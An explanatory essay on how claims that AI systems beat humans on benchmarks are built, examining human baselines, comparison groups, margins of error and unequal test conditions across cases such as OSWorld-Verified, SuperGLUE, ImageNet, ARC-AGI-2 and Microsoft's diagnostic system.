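# "Better than human" benchmark claims and what they show about real usefulness

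## What a "better than human" score claims

AI developers often report that a system has scored higher than people on a test. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and reported that the model had completed 75.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". OSWorld-Verified is a test of operating a desktop computer, in which the model sees screenshots and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. OpenAI measured roughly whether GPT-5.4 completed a larger share of these tasks than some group of people did. A reader might also conclude that the model uses a computer better than most people, or that an office could immediately give it a clerk's work, but those conclusions require further facts about who the people were, how the test was run and what the office needs.

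"Better than human" claims are about thirty years old. The examples in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) begin with game-playing programs in 1995, followed by image recognition in 2015 and language tasks in 2021. The best-known image test of that period was ImageNet, in which software sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Reported error rates on it fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025). By 2026 developers were comparing their systems with doctors on diagnosis and with professionals on office work. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 matched or beat industry professionals in 83.0% of comparisons on GDPval, a test that calls for work products such as spreadsheets and sales presentations from 44 occupations.

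### The parts of the claim

OSWorld-Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare systems. Its human baseline, the score that represents people in the comparison, is 72.4%. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, wrote the original 369 tasks and gave them to computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the particular programs before. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks, taking a median of just under two minutes per task. The best model at the time completed 12.24%.

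XLANG, the research group behind OSWorld, later fixed more than 300 issues in the benchmark, including ambiguous tasks and unreliable checks, and released the repaired version as OSWorld-Verified. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 on the repaired version but took the human score from the 2024 paper, as it acknowledged in a footnote. So the students and the model took slightly different tests. People would probably also score somewhat higher on the repaired tasks, since a faulty check can mark a correct human answer wrong, but we can't tell how much higher from the two published scores.

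The margin is also thin. If the repaired version still has 369 tasks, 2.6 percentage points comes to about ten tasks. Suppose we treat the tasks as a random sample of the computer chores that the designers could have picked, and the two scores as independent. Then the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.750 \times 0.250}{369} + \frac{0.724 \times 0.276}{369}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points, which is more than the gap itself. (GPT-5.4 wasn't the first model over the line, either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 72.7% at its own release, according to heise online's *GPT-5.4*.) A system that beats the baseline by twenty points removes this particular doubt, and every other question about the claim stays open.

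To score anything, a tester needs an answer key that defines what counts as correct. In OSWorld, the key is a set of small programs that inspect the computer afterwards, for instance to check whether the browser still holds cookies from Amazon. In many other benchmarks, the key is a set of answers, or labels, written by people. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that treating human labels as the truth amounts to assuming that people are better than any model trained on those labels, even though people make mistakes when they write them.

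Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, uses chess to show the limits of grading against expert judgment. In 1970 a tester could have graded chess programs by how often they found the move a grandmaster recommended, and the grades would have ranked programs well for decades. By the late 1990s the grandmasters' moves weren't always the ones that won games, and a decade later the grades would have been meaningless. Chess programs can be ranked by playing each other instead, but medical scans have no equivalent test. If a radiologist has labelled a scan "healthy" and a system correctly detects a tumour the radiologist couldn't see, the system is marked wrong, at least until somebody follows up the patient.

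Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a benchmark's phenomenon, task and metric. In GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A score measures performance on the task by that metric, but announcements tend to be about the phenomenon, which requires further evidence. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

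People sometimes confuse beating the human baseline with saturation, which is when top systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with an index. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by an estimate of the gap's standard error to get $R$, then computes $e^{-R^2}$. The paper calls saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which means the gap is at most about 0.6 standard errors. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 reached that level. The definition deliberately leaves out human performance, since models can pass people and still differ measurably from one another. GPT-5.4 passed the human baseline while failing a quarter of the tasks, so better systems still have a lot of room to score higher.

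### Above which people?

"Superhuman" has no agreed meaning, partly because there is no agreed human level. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that people differ enormously in their ability at any given kind of cognitive work. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reserve the word for systems that outperform 100% of humans. They place Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, one level lower, at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Manheim uses the word for systems that are "far better than the top humans". OpenAI's phrase "surpassing human performance" refers to the average result of a group of students. The weakest claim is a superhuman score, which means only that a system scored above the human baseline on a given benchmark.

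An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a benchmark has 100 contracts, each with one faulty clause, and a system finds 84 of the faults. Ten contract lawyers take the same test and find 52, 58, 83, 85, 86, 87, 88, 89, 90 and 92.

| Human comparison | Faults found | The system's 84 is |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 200 people hired online | 61 | above |
| Average of the ten lawyers | 81 | above |
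| Median of the ten lawyers | 86.5 | below |
| Best of the ten lawyers | 92 | below |
| Three of the lawyers working as a team | 95 | below |
| A large firm with a month and no budget limit | 99 | below |

The developer can truthfully announce that the system beats the average expert, because two low-scoring lawyers pull the mean down to 81. Seven of the ten lawyers still scored higher than the system. On Morris and colleagues' scale, the system would not even reach "Competent", which starts at the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill.

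The relevant row depends on who would otherwise do the work. A score of 84 is a large improvement for a tenant who would otherwise read the contract alone and find faults at the same rate as the online participants. A bank that already employs the lawyer who scored 92 would want the system only if it saved money or time.

The choice of comparison group can greatly change a headline score. OpenAI's GPT-4 became known for scoring in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. A later analysis, which the newsletter One Useful Thing summarised, put it in the 69th percentile of all test-takers and the 48th percentile of those who passed, who are a stronger group.

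The strength of a claim to be "better than everyone we tested" depends on how many people the tester recruited. A system that is better than exactly 99% of a population has about a 90% chance of beating all of ten people drawn at random from it ($0.99^{10}$) and about a 0.4% chance of beating all of 555 ($0.99^{555}$). In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose reporting the percentage of a representative sample that a system outperforms. They considered requiring the system to match the sample's best score and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Their sample would consist of adults with at least an upper secondary education, so a high percentile would not by itself show that a system beats specialists.

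The figure of 555 comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), which compared GPT-4.5 with 555 participants on how closely their judgements of everyday behaviour matched the group's average. GPT-4.5 came closer than every participant, and closer than 553 of them when it had to answer in whole numbers as they did. By the arithmetic above, that is strong evidence of a place near the very top of the population. But the scoring treated the group's average as the correct answer, so the group as a whole had zero error by definition and no system could have beaten it.

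In forecasting, AI systems are usually compared with teams. "Superforecaster-level" in recent studies often refers to the pooled prediction of several experts, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The forecasting platform Metaculus, for instance, has tested a combination of the best AI systems against groups of about ten expert forecasters on around 100 questions. Pooling cancels some individual errors, so a group's forecast is normally harder to beat than a typical member's.

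The most demanding human baseline is the best result that any number of people could produce with any budget. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) needed such a standard to define superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, but found that it moves, since people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, people could pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answers. Genewein and colleagues therefore fixed the standard as what tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts could achieve by working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. No ordinary benchmark has a human baseline close to that, and a claim to have beaten people without qualification usually rests on a much smaller comparison.

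### From the score to the benefit

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark score as a measurement that supports a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions. They write this as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that the measurement ($M$) and the assumptions ($A$) together imply the inference ($I$). Stronger inferences need more assumptions, each of which can be checked separately. The claim that a system beats people and is therefore useful depends on a chain of seven assumptions.

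1. The two scores are sound. Enough people took the test, they tried, and the tester counted correctly.
2. People and the system worked under comparable conditions, with similar time, tools, instructions and number of attempts. Settings on the machine's side can matter a great deal. OpenAI first reported 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified for its previous model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and later 74.0% with a setting that kept screenshots at their original resolution. That one change took the model from well below the human baseline to above it.
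3. The scoring rewards the right thing. A program that inspects the final state of a computer could pass a botched job, or fail a good one that took an unexpected route.
4. The result holds on new cases, and doesn't depend on test items that the system met in training or on quirks of this particular set.
5. The tasks resemble real work, including its length, its mess and the cost of mistakes.
6. People who use the system do better than they would have done without it.
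7. What improves is what those people wanted, and not merely something easy to count.

If one step in the inference fails, the earlier steps still hold. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a comparison from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who likened such steps to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can stop the crossing while the others remain intact. For example, when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs. The old scores remained correct for the old photographs but overestimated performance on new ones. The ranking of the models held, so the conclusion that one model classified images better than another was still valid.

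A system that outperforms most people can also be less useful in practice because it is hard to use. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures were better than most people can draw. They added that it might be only "Competent" in practice, since most users found it too hard to write prompts that produced its best pictures.

A flaw in the reasoning behind a "better than human" claim doesn't prove the opposite, though critics occasionally write as if it did. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of superhuman claims in language understanding, found no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, but also no basis for claiming that people were still better. A system may also be useful for reasons that no benchmark captured, which is why Burnell and colleagues want developers to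 test it on the actual workflow as well. In OpenAI's announcement, for example, one customer reported that GPT-5.4 succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time across roughly 30,000 property-tax and homeowners'-association websites, against 73% to 79% for earlier models. OpenAI chose the testimonial, so it deserves some skepticism, but even without a human baseline it is more informative than the 75.0% benchmark score for a firm that has to get through those websites.

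## How the human score is produced

A human baseline comes from a small experiment in which a tester recruits, trains and pays people, picks the test items, and combines the answers into a score. Any of these choices can raise or lower the score by several points, but readers of a later announcement usually see only the score.

### Recruiting, paying and testing people

Some of the best-documented examples come from language benchmarks that predate today's chatbots. SuperGLUE is a set of ten tasks in understanding written English, and SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. By early 2023, seven systems ranked above people on SuperGLUE's leaderboard and 29 on the leaderboard for SQuAD's second version. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, by Tedeschi and colleagues, examines how researchers obtained the human scores.

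For six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, the benchmark's creators hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, at $23.75 an hour. The workers practised on 30 examples per task, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the real test. Five of them then answered each of 100 items per task, and the creators took the most common answer. For the other four tasks, the creators used human scores from earlier papers, whose methods varied a lot. Here are four of the ten tasks, with the best score among the five top-ranked systems.

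| Task | Items people answered | How researchers combined answers | Hourly pay | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 100 (3% of the test) | majority vote of five | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 500 of 3,000 | majority vote of five | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC: does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 300 of 1,400 | average of four people's scores | not stated | 80.0 | 77.7 |
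| MultiRC: questions that draw on several sentences | all 166 | majority vote of four | not stated | 81.8 | 89.6 |

The systems answered every item, but on most tasks people answered only a sample. An unusually easy or hard sample could therefore shift the human score without changing the systems' scores. The creators could have avoided this with almost no extra work by also scoring the systems on just the items that people had answered.

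Pay varied even more than the table shows. ReCoRD, a task about news articles, paid 2,257 online workers $3.60 an hour. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that the low pay explains part of the gap on that task, where people scored 91.7 and the best system 96.4. This is plausible, since people who earn more by finishing quickly have little reason to reread a passage. But nobody tested it, and the BoolQ workers, who earned more than six times as much, also trailed the best system. To measure the effect of pay, a researcher would have to give the same items to two groups paid at different rates.

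SQuAD's creators advised workers on the first version to answer five questions in two minutes, at $9 an hour. They then treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the other workers' answers as the key. Workers had to select a stretch of text, so if one selected "1912" and the others selected "in 1912", a strict comparison would count a human error even though they all agreed on the fact. The best systems beat people by 8.3 points on this version. On the second version, for which the creators combined several workers' answers by majority vote, the margin was 4.1 points. (The second version also added questions with no answer, so the vote may not be the whole reason.)

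Some of these choices raised the human score. SuperGLUE's qualifying round removed the weaker half of the workers, so the baseline on those six tasks represents better-than-typical online workers, and on two of the tasks it reached 100%. Tedeschi and colleagues didn't conclude whether humans or models were better, because nobody had compared them under the right conditions. Their assessment of the models is out of date, since it covered specialised systems from 2022 and earlier, but the problems they found with the human scores apply whichever model is tested.

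### Combining the answers

The four people who took the WiC test scored between 79% and 82%, and the reported baseline is their average, 80%. On most of the other tasks, researchers reported a majority vote. Suppose that five people answer each WiC question, that each is right 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The vote is right whenever at least three of them are right:

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 \approx 0.942$$

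So the same people would get a baseline of 94.2% instead of 80%. A system that scored 90% would be well above human level under the 80% baseline but below it under the 94.2% baseline.

Real people's mistakes aren't independent, because a misleading question tends to mislead many of them. If everyone gets the same tenth of the questions wrong and is right eight times out of nine on the rest, each person still averages 80%, but the vote scores only 89.0%. A vote on WiC would probably have scored below 94.2%, but researchers could have measured this only by having several people answer the same items.

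Majority voting can also lower a human baseline. If each of five people has a 40% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, perhaps because the wording invites the wrong answer, the majority is right only about 32% of the time. On a benchmark full of such questions, the group would score lower than its typical member.

### The margin of error

People scored 89.0% on BoolQ and the best system scored 92.4%. With 100 items, the standard error of the human score is

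$$\sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{100}} \approx 0.031$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6 points. The human score on the whole test could easily lie anywhere from 83% to 95%. The system's score has a margin of only about one point, since it answered more than 3,000 items. But a precise score for the system can't make up for a vague one for people, and the 3.4-point gap doesn't settle which was better. The creators would have needed about 940 items to get the human margin down to 2 points.

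The 89.0% is also the score of a five-person vote, so a typical worker probably scored lower. The evidence that the system beat a typical worker is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beat the group, although the leaderboard has only one row for human performance.

Small samples can also miss human errors. On COPA, a SuperGLUE task about causes and effects, people scored 100% on their 100 items and the best system scored 99.4%. A group that gets 3% of all such items wrong still has about a 5% chance of getting 100 out of 100 right ($0.97^{100}$), so the result is consistent with a true human accuracy as low as roughly 97%. The system could therefore be more accurate than people on COPA, even though the leaderboard ranked people higher.

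### When researchers measure again

The widely cited human error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs, came from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) describes two annotators who each had five guesses per image. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% of them wrong. The second practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Google's winning system from 2014 had an error rate of 6.7%, so it did worse than the first annotator but much better than the second.

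In 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet and put "surpassing human-level performance" in the title of its paper. Its model beat the first annotator by 0.16 points, but the 95% margin of error on that annotator's score was about 1.1 points. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people much more thoroughly and accepted more than one correct label per image. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. By the standard of an expert labeller, models therefore reached human-level performance about five years after the headlines announced it.

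Speech recognition had a similar dispute, but there two companies measured people on the same recordings. The recordings came from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers, and CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives. Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate, roughly the share of words that are wrong, missing or added. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) at Microsoft announced "human parity" after measuring both people and their own system. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) at IBM then measured people again.

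| | People, according to Microsoft | People, according to IBM | Microsoft's 2016 system | IBM's 2017 system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 5.9% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| CallHome | 11.3% | 6.8% | 11.0% | 10.3% |

Both systems were better than people on both sets of calls by Microsoft's human figures, but worse by IBM's. On CallHome, the two human figures differed by 4.5 points, far more than the two systems did. Microsoft had slipped the recordings into a contractor's weekly batch of ordinary work, where one person transcribed each call and a second corrected it. IBM had three transcribers work separately, had a fourth check their transcripts, and quoted the best result of the three. Neither figure is a mistake, since Microsoft's is closer to what a customer would get from a transcription service and IBM's is closer to what careful people can do. In August 2017, Microsoft reported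 a system at 5.1% on Switchboard, which matched IBM's human figure too.

### The average person or the whole group

For harder benchmarks, testers often report how many problems at least one person or team could solve. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, which held a competition at MIT in 2025 to obtain a human score. About forty strong undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They competed for cash prizes and could use the internet but not AI tools. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, which was above the average team's score by less than one problem and below the eight teams' combined score.

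Neither human figure is quite fair. No team had experts in all four advanced subjects, so the average understates what a complete team would do. The pooled figure gives people eight tries at each problem, while the model had one. If each team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, at least one team would have solved about 81% of them ($1 - 0.81^8$). The actual figure was 35%, which means the teams mostly solved the same few problems.

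Epoch AI also chose problems to suit the people who came, because it wanted to compare reasoning and not breadth of knowledge. That favoured the teams, but 70% of the competition problems came from the research-level tier, compared with 40% of the full benchmark. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to correct for this, the human scores rose to about 30% for the average team and 52% for all teams together. But with the same correction, o4-mini should have scored about 37% on the full benchmark, and it had scored 19%. If the correction inflated the human scores by the same factor, they should be nearer 15% and 27%. Epoch AI also doubted the method, but still thought the most informative baseline was between 30% and 50%.

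That range matters much less now than it did when the best models scored about 20%. Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then scored 87% on the three tiers the competition drew from. On Tier 4, a separate set of even harder problems, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% in September 2026. The human results predate the corrections, but lifting the teams to 87% would take an enormous number of wrongly marked answers. The time limit is a stronger objection, because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the teams had less than an hour of one person's time for each. The models have clearly passed these teams, but the competition doesn't show how specialists with a free week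 would compare.

The gap between average and pooled human scores is larger on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The leaderboard lists a human score of 100%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the organisation that runs the benchmark, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two of them solved it. The 100% is therefore the share of tasks that at least two people solved, not any one person's score. The 98% listed for the older ARC-AGI-1 was one person's score.

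A post titled *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* works out a lower figure from a chart in ARC Prize's own paper. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each of the 120 tasks used to score models solved it, so the average human score was 53% or lower. This is an outsider's estimate, and ARC Prize itself has published averages of 60% and 75%, although the 75% seems to include many easier practice tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, which is about level with the post's 53% figure but 47 points below a baseline of 100%.

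ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people had solved, which made the 100% human score inevitable. Some very hard tasks also got in by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task, there is still about a 26% chance that two or more people in a random group of nine will solve it, and the task then enters the benchmark as something people can do. The payment scheme may have lowered the average human score. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, so they could earn the most by skipping any task that looked slow.

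The post considers two explanations for the low average. Many tasks might have several reasonable answers, so that even a perfect solver would often miss the intended one, or the tasks might be hard. Later scores support the second explanation. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%, which would be very unlikely if half the tasks came down to a guess between equally good answers. By any published estimate, these models score far above the average person on this test. They are still below the listed human score of 100%, but that figure combines the successes of many people, so comparing it with one model's score doesn't show that people are better at the puzzles.

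### Reporting how people took the test

Readers can tell which of these things happened only if someone reports it. Often there is no human score at all. *HumanVQA* (2026) found one for only 49 of 101 visual benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard that covers human baselines in some detail. They wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version applies only to tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of its items would suit any benchmark.

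A developer that uses a human baseline should report at least the following:

- how many people took part, and their qualifications (for experts, the exact field and their education or experience)
- a suitable summary of their scores, such as the mean
- how much time they had, and what resources they could use

For full credit, the developer must also report how the participants were recruited, what motivated them, how long they spent on a typical question, the margin of error on their score, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. All of this has to appear in the developer's own report, even if someone else tested the people years earlier; a footnote to an older paper isn't enough. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer some other comparison.

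These rules would have exposed most of the problems with SuperGLUE's human scores but not fixed them, because STREAM grades only how a test is reported. A developer could describe a baseline from hurried workers paid $3.60 an hour and still earn full credit.

The available evidence on whether developers follow the standard mostly covers their reporting before it existed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard, so they can't show whether developers have adopted it. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. A typical test in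 any single report met far fewer than 16.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about solving problems in laboratory work, but Google DeepMind didn't report the experts' score. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's results on six tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the experts on three and possibly level with them on the others. The original report showed only that it had improved on earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues noted that their own comparison was flawed because the experts had answered a harder version of the virology questions than the model had.

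In this field, a human score that is too low or too high can cause problems. If the experts were tired or badly paid, their score will be too low, and an ordinary model may look dangerous. The score will be too high if it combines the best answers from a large group, or if the questions were chosen to suit the participants. Developers sometimes rule out a serious risk because a model scored below the experts, so an inflated human score could lead them to release a model with too few safeguards.

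Tedeschi and colleagues recommended publishing every participant's individual answers, which STREAM doesn't require. Anyone could then calculate the average, the majority vote and the best person's score, and choose the one that fits their question. ARC Prize has since put data from its human testing of ARC-AGI-2 online.

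## Unequal test conditions for people and machines

The human score also depends on the test protocol, meaning how much time people get, which tools they can use, what they know beforehand, how they answer and how many attempts they have. Changing just one of these can move people from above a model's score to below it, even if every question stays the same.

### One set of pictures, four human scores

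*HumanVQA* measured how much the protocol matters for questions about pictures. The researchers, at the California Institute of Technology, first checked the papers behind the 49 visual benchmarks that had a human baseline. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The original testers may have been careful, but nobody can repeat their tests without those details.

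The researchers then ran their own tests with 153 people and 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. In the main online experiment, 100 people chose between two possible answers to each question. They saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds, which is usually too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either only after the picture or before it as well. Here is how often they were right:

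| | Question only after the picture | Question before the picture too |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Picture shown for as long as the person liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 scored higher than people who got a glimpse and read the question afterwards. Only six scored higher than people who read the question first and took their time. So seven models had a superhuman score under one protocol but not the other, although their answers were the same in both comparisons.

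The drop from 13 models to six probably exaggerates the usual problem, because a benchmark designer is unlikely to base a human baseline on pictures shown for 80 milliseconds. The two conditions without a time limit are more realistic, and human accuracy still differs by 5.2 points between them, twice the margin by which GPT-5.4 beat the students on OSWorld-Verified. A paper that reports only "human accuracy" could have used either condition.

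The screen can affect people's scores even more than the time limit does. V\* is a benchmark about small details in large pictures, and its published human score is 98.95%. In *HumanVQA*, people scored at most 60.6% on V\*, where guessing between the two answers would give 50%. The pictures were at most 6.7 inches wide and people couldn't zoom in, so the researchers suspect that some of the details were too small to see. On one V\* question, 13 of 14 chatbot-type models were right, compared with at most two in five people under any condition. This result is very weak evidence that the models understand pictures better than people do.

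For 192 of the questions, another 33 people chose from the original two to five answers. Among those who read the question first and took their time, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 57.8%. But they may have known almost as much as the first group. Suppose that people either know an answer or guess at random. If their accuracy is $a$ and the chance of a lucky guess is $c$, the share of answers they know is

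$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

This comes to 47% with two options ($c = 0.5$) and 44% with the original options ($c \approx 0.25$), so most of the 16-point drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. The models lost 18 to 26 points from the same change. A tester who gave people two options and models four or five would therefore create a large gap even if both were equally able.

The researchers recommend the following protocol for human baselines on visual benchmarks:

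- Show people the question first, and let them look at the picture for as long as they like.
- Give people and models the same questions, answer options and scoring.
- If small details matter, let people zoom in or see the picture at full resolution, or else label the human score as limited by the display.
- Report the viewing time, question order, picture size and resolution, viewing distance, answer format, number of people per question and how much they agreed.

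They chose the first rule because it comes closest to how models take these tests, and because people agreed with one another most under it. It gives a standard reference point, but people could do better with a magnifier and more time.

### Physicians with and without books

The format of medical tests used to favour models. Multiple-choice questions come with a neat summary of the patient, but real patients arrive without one. AI already gets close to 100% on such questions, Dominic King of Microsoft told Reuters (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

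Microsoft therefore built a test in which the physician or the AI has to find the information. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or AI then asks questions and orders tests, and a separate language model with access to the full case file returns only the findings requested. The physician or AI can commit to one diagnosis at any point, and another model compares it with the published one.

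Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of the most likely diseases, and another argues against the leading diagnosis. The most accurate version got 85.5% of the cases right, while 21 physicians averaged 20%.

People and machine used the same kind of text interface, but several other conditions differed:

- **Attempts.** The 85.5% came from running several panels separately and having another panel choose the final diagnosis. A single panel scored 81.9%.
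- **Preparation.** Microsoft could adjust the system on 248 of the cases before the final test on the other 56. A physician would have had to practise on a large stack of these cases to be equally prepared.
- **Time.** The physicians had no time limit, but Microsoft asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.
- **Cases.** The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the system's headline score covers all 304.
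- **Resources.** Microsoft told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online sources.

The first two differences can't explain much of the gap. OpenAI's o3, the model MAI-DxO runs on, scored 78.6% with a simple prompt and no panel, so the panel, the adjustments and the repeated runs accounted for about 7 points of a lead of more than 65. The choice of cases doesn't explain the gap either, since the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set. The effect of hurrying is harder to judge, because nobody tested physicians who had an hour per case.

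Microsoft had good reason to restrict the physicians' resources, since they could otherwise have found the original cases online. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, also defended the restriction as a "fair comparison to raw human performance". But during the test, a language model can draw on the enormous amount of text it was trained on, while a physician who can't open a textbook can rely only on memory. Neither side could look anything up, but the restriction put the physicians at a much greater disadvantage.

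Microsoft announced a follow-up study in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) when the journal *Science* published it that October. This time, physicians could use textbooks and the internet for some of their results. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the new scores, shown here beside the old ones.

| Study of the difficult journal cases | What physicians could consult | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
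|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | nothing | 20% | 85.5% |
| 2026 | nothing | 22% | 83% |
| 2026 | textbooks and the internet | 36% | 83% |

In the second study, physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with them, which puts the effect of references at about 14 points. This estimate assumes that the physicians in the two conditions were equally good and had equally hard cases. Comparing the 36% with the 20% from the other study gives a worse estimate, because the two studies may have used different physicians and a different selection of cases.

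MAI-DxO's drop from 85.5% to 83% doesn't mean it got worse, because the first figure came from the version that combined several runs, and the underlying models had also changed. The best results in 2026 came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. The report also says that, in the study's data, much of the improvement in diagnosis came from stronger underlying models, and Microsoft's panel added to it.

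If we accept the estimate of 14 points, access to references reduced the system's lead from 61 points to 47, and from "four times as accurate as physicians" to "more than twice as accurate". So the closed-book rule inflated the 2025 headline, but most of the lead remained when Microsoft dropped the rule. Physicians with internet access could also have come across the published case, but that would have raised their score, so it can't explain the remaining 47 points.

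The second study also covered more typical cases from emergency departments, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. These cases partly address a limitation that Nori and colleagues had noted in their first study, whose journal cases were picked for being difficult and instructive and included no patients who turned out to be healthy. The lead was smaller on the emergency cases, at 33 points, but because the cases changed, we can't tell from the smaller lead how much references help on ordinary patients.

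Both studies compared the system with individual physicians, and on the hard cases these were generalists. In a large hospital, specialists or a team would normally handle such patients. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital's worth of them. I expect a team would score well above the physicians' 36%, but Microsoft hasn't tested one. For a patient at a remote clinic with one general practitioner and an internet connection, the system's 83% against the physicians' 36% is close to the relevant comparison.

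Cost also depends on the settings. King and Nori reported that MAI-DxO was both more accurate than physicians and cheaper, counting the price of the tests it ordered. That is true of a version that scored 79.9% and cost about $2,400 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. The version that scored 85.5% cost $7,184 per case. Microsoft's two best-known claims about the system in 2025, the accuracy record and the savings, therefore describe different versions.

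### Accountants without an office

In October 2026 the company Mercor reported an even larger gap in accounting. Barton (2026) writes in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* that Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years of experience. They worked on four month-end closes, in which an accountant settles a company's books for the month. For each close, they had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and fill in a table.

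The accountants averaged about 37%, and their best attempts reached about 90%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. Most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours, while the model always finished in under ten minutes. Retries can't have helped the model, since it never failed.

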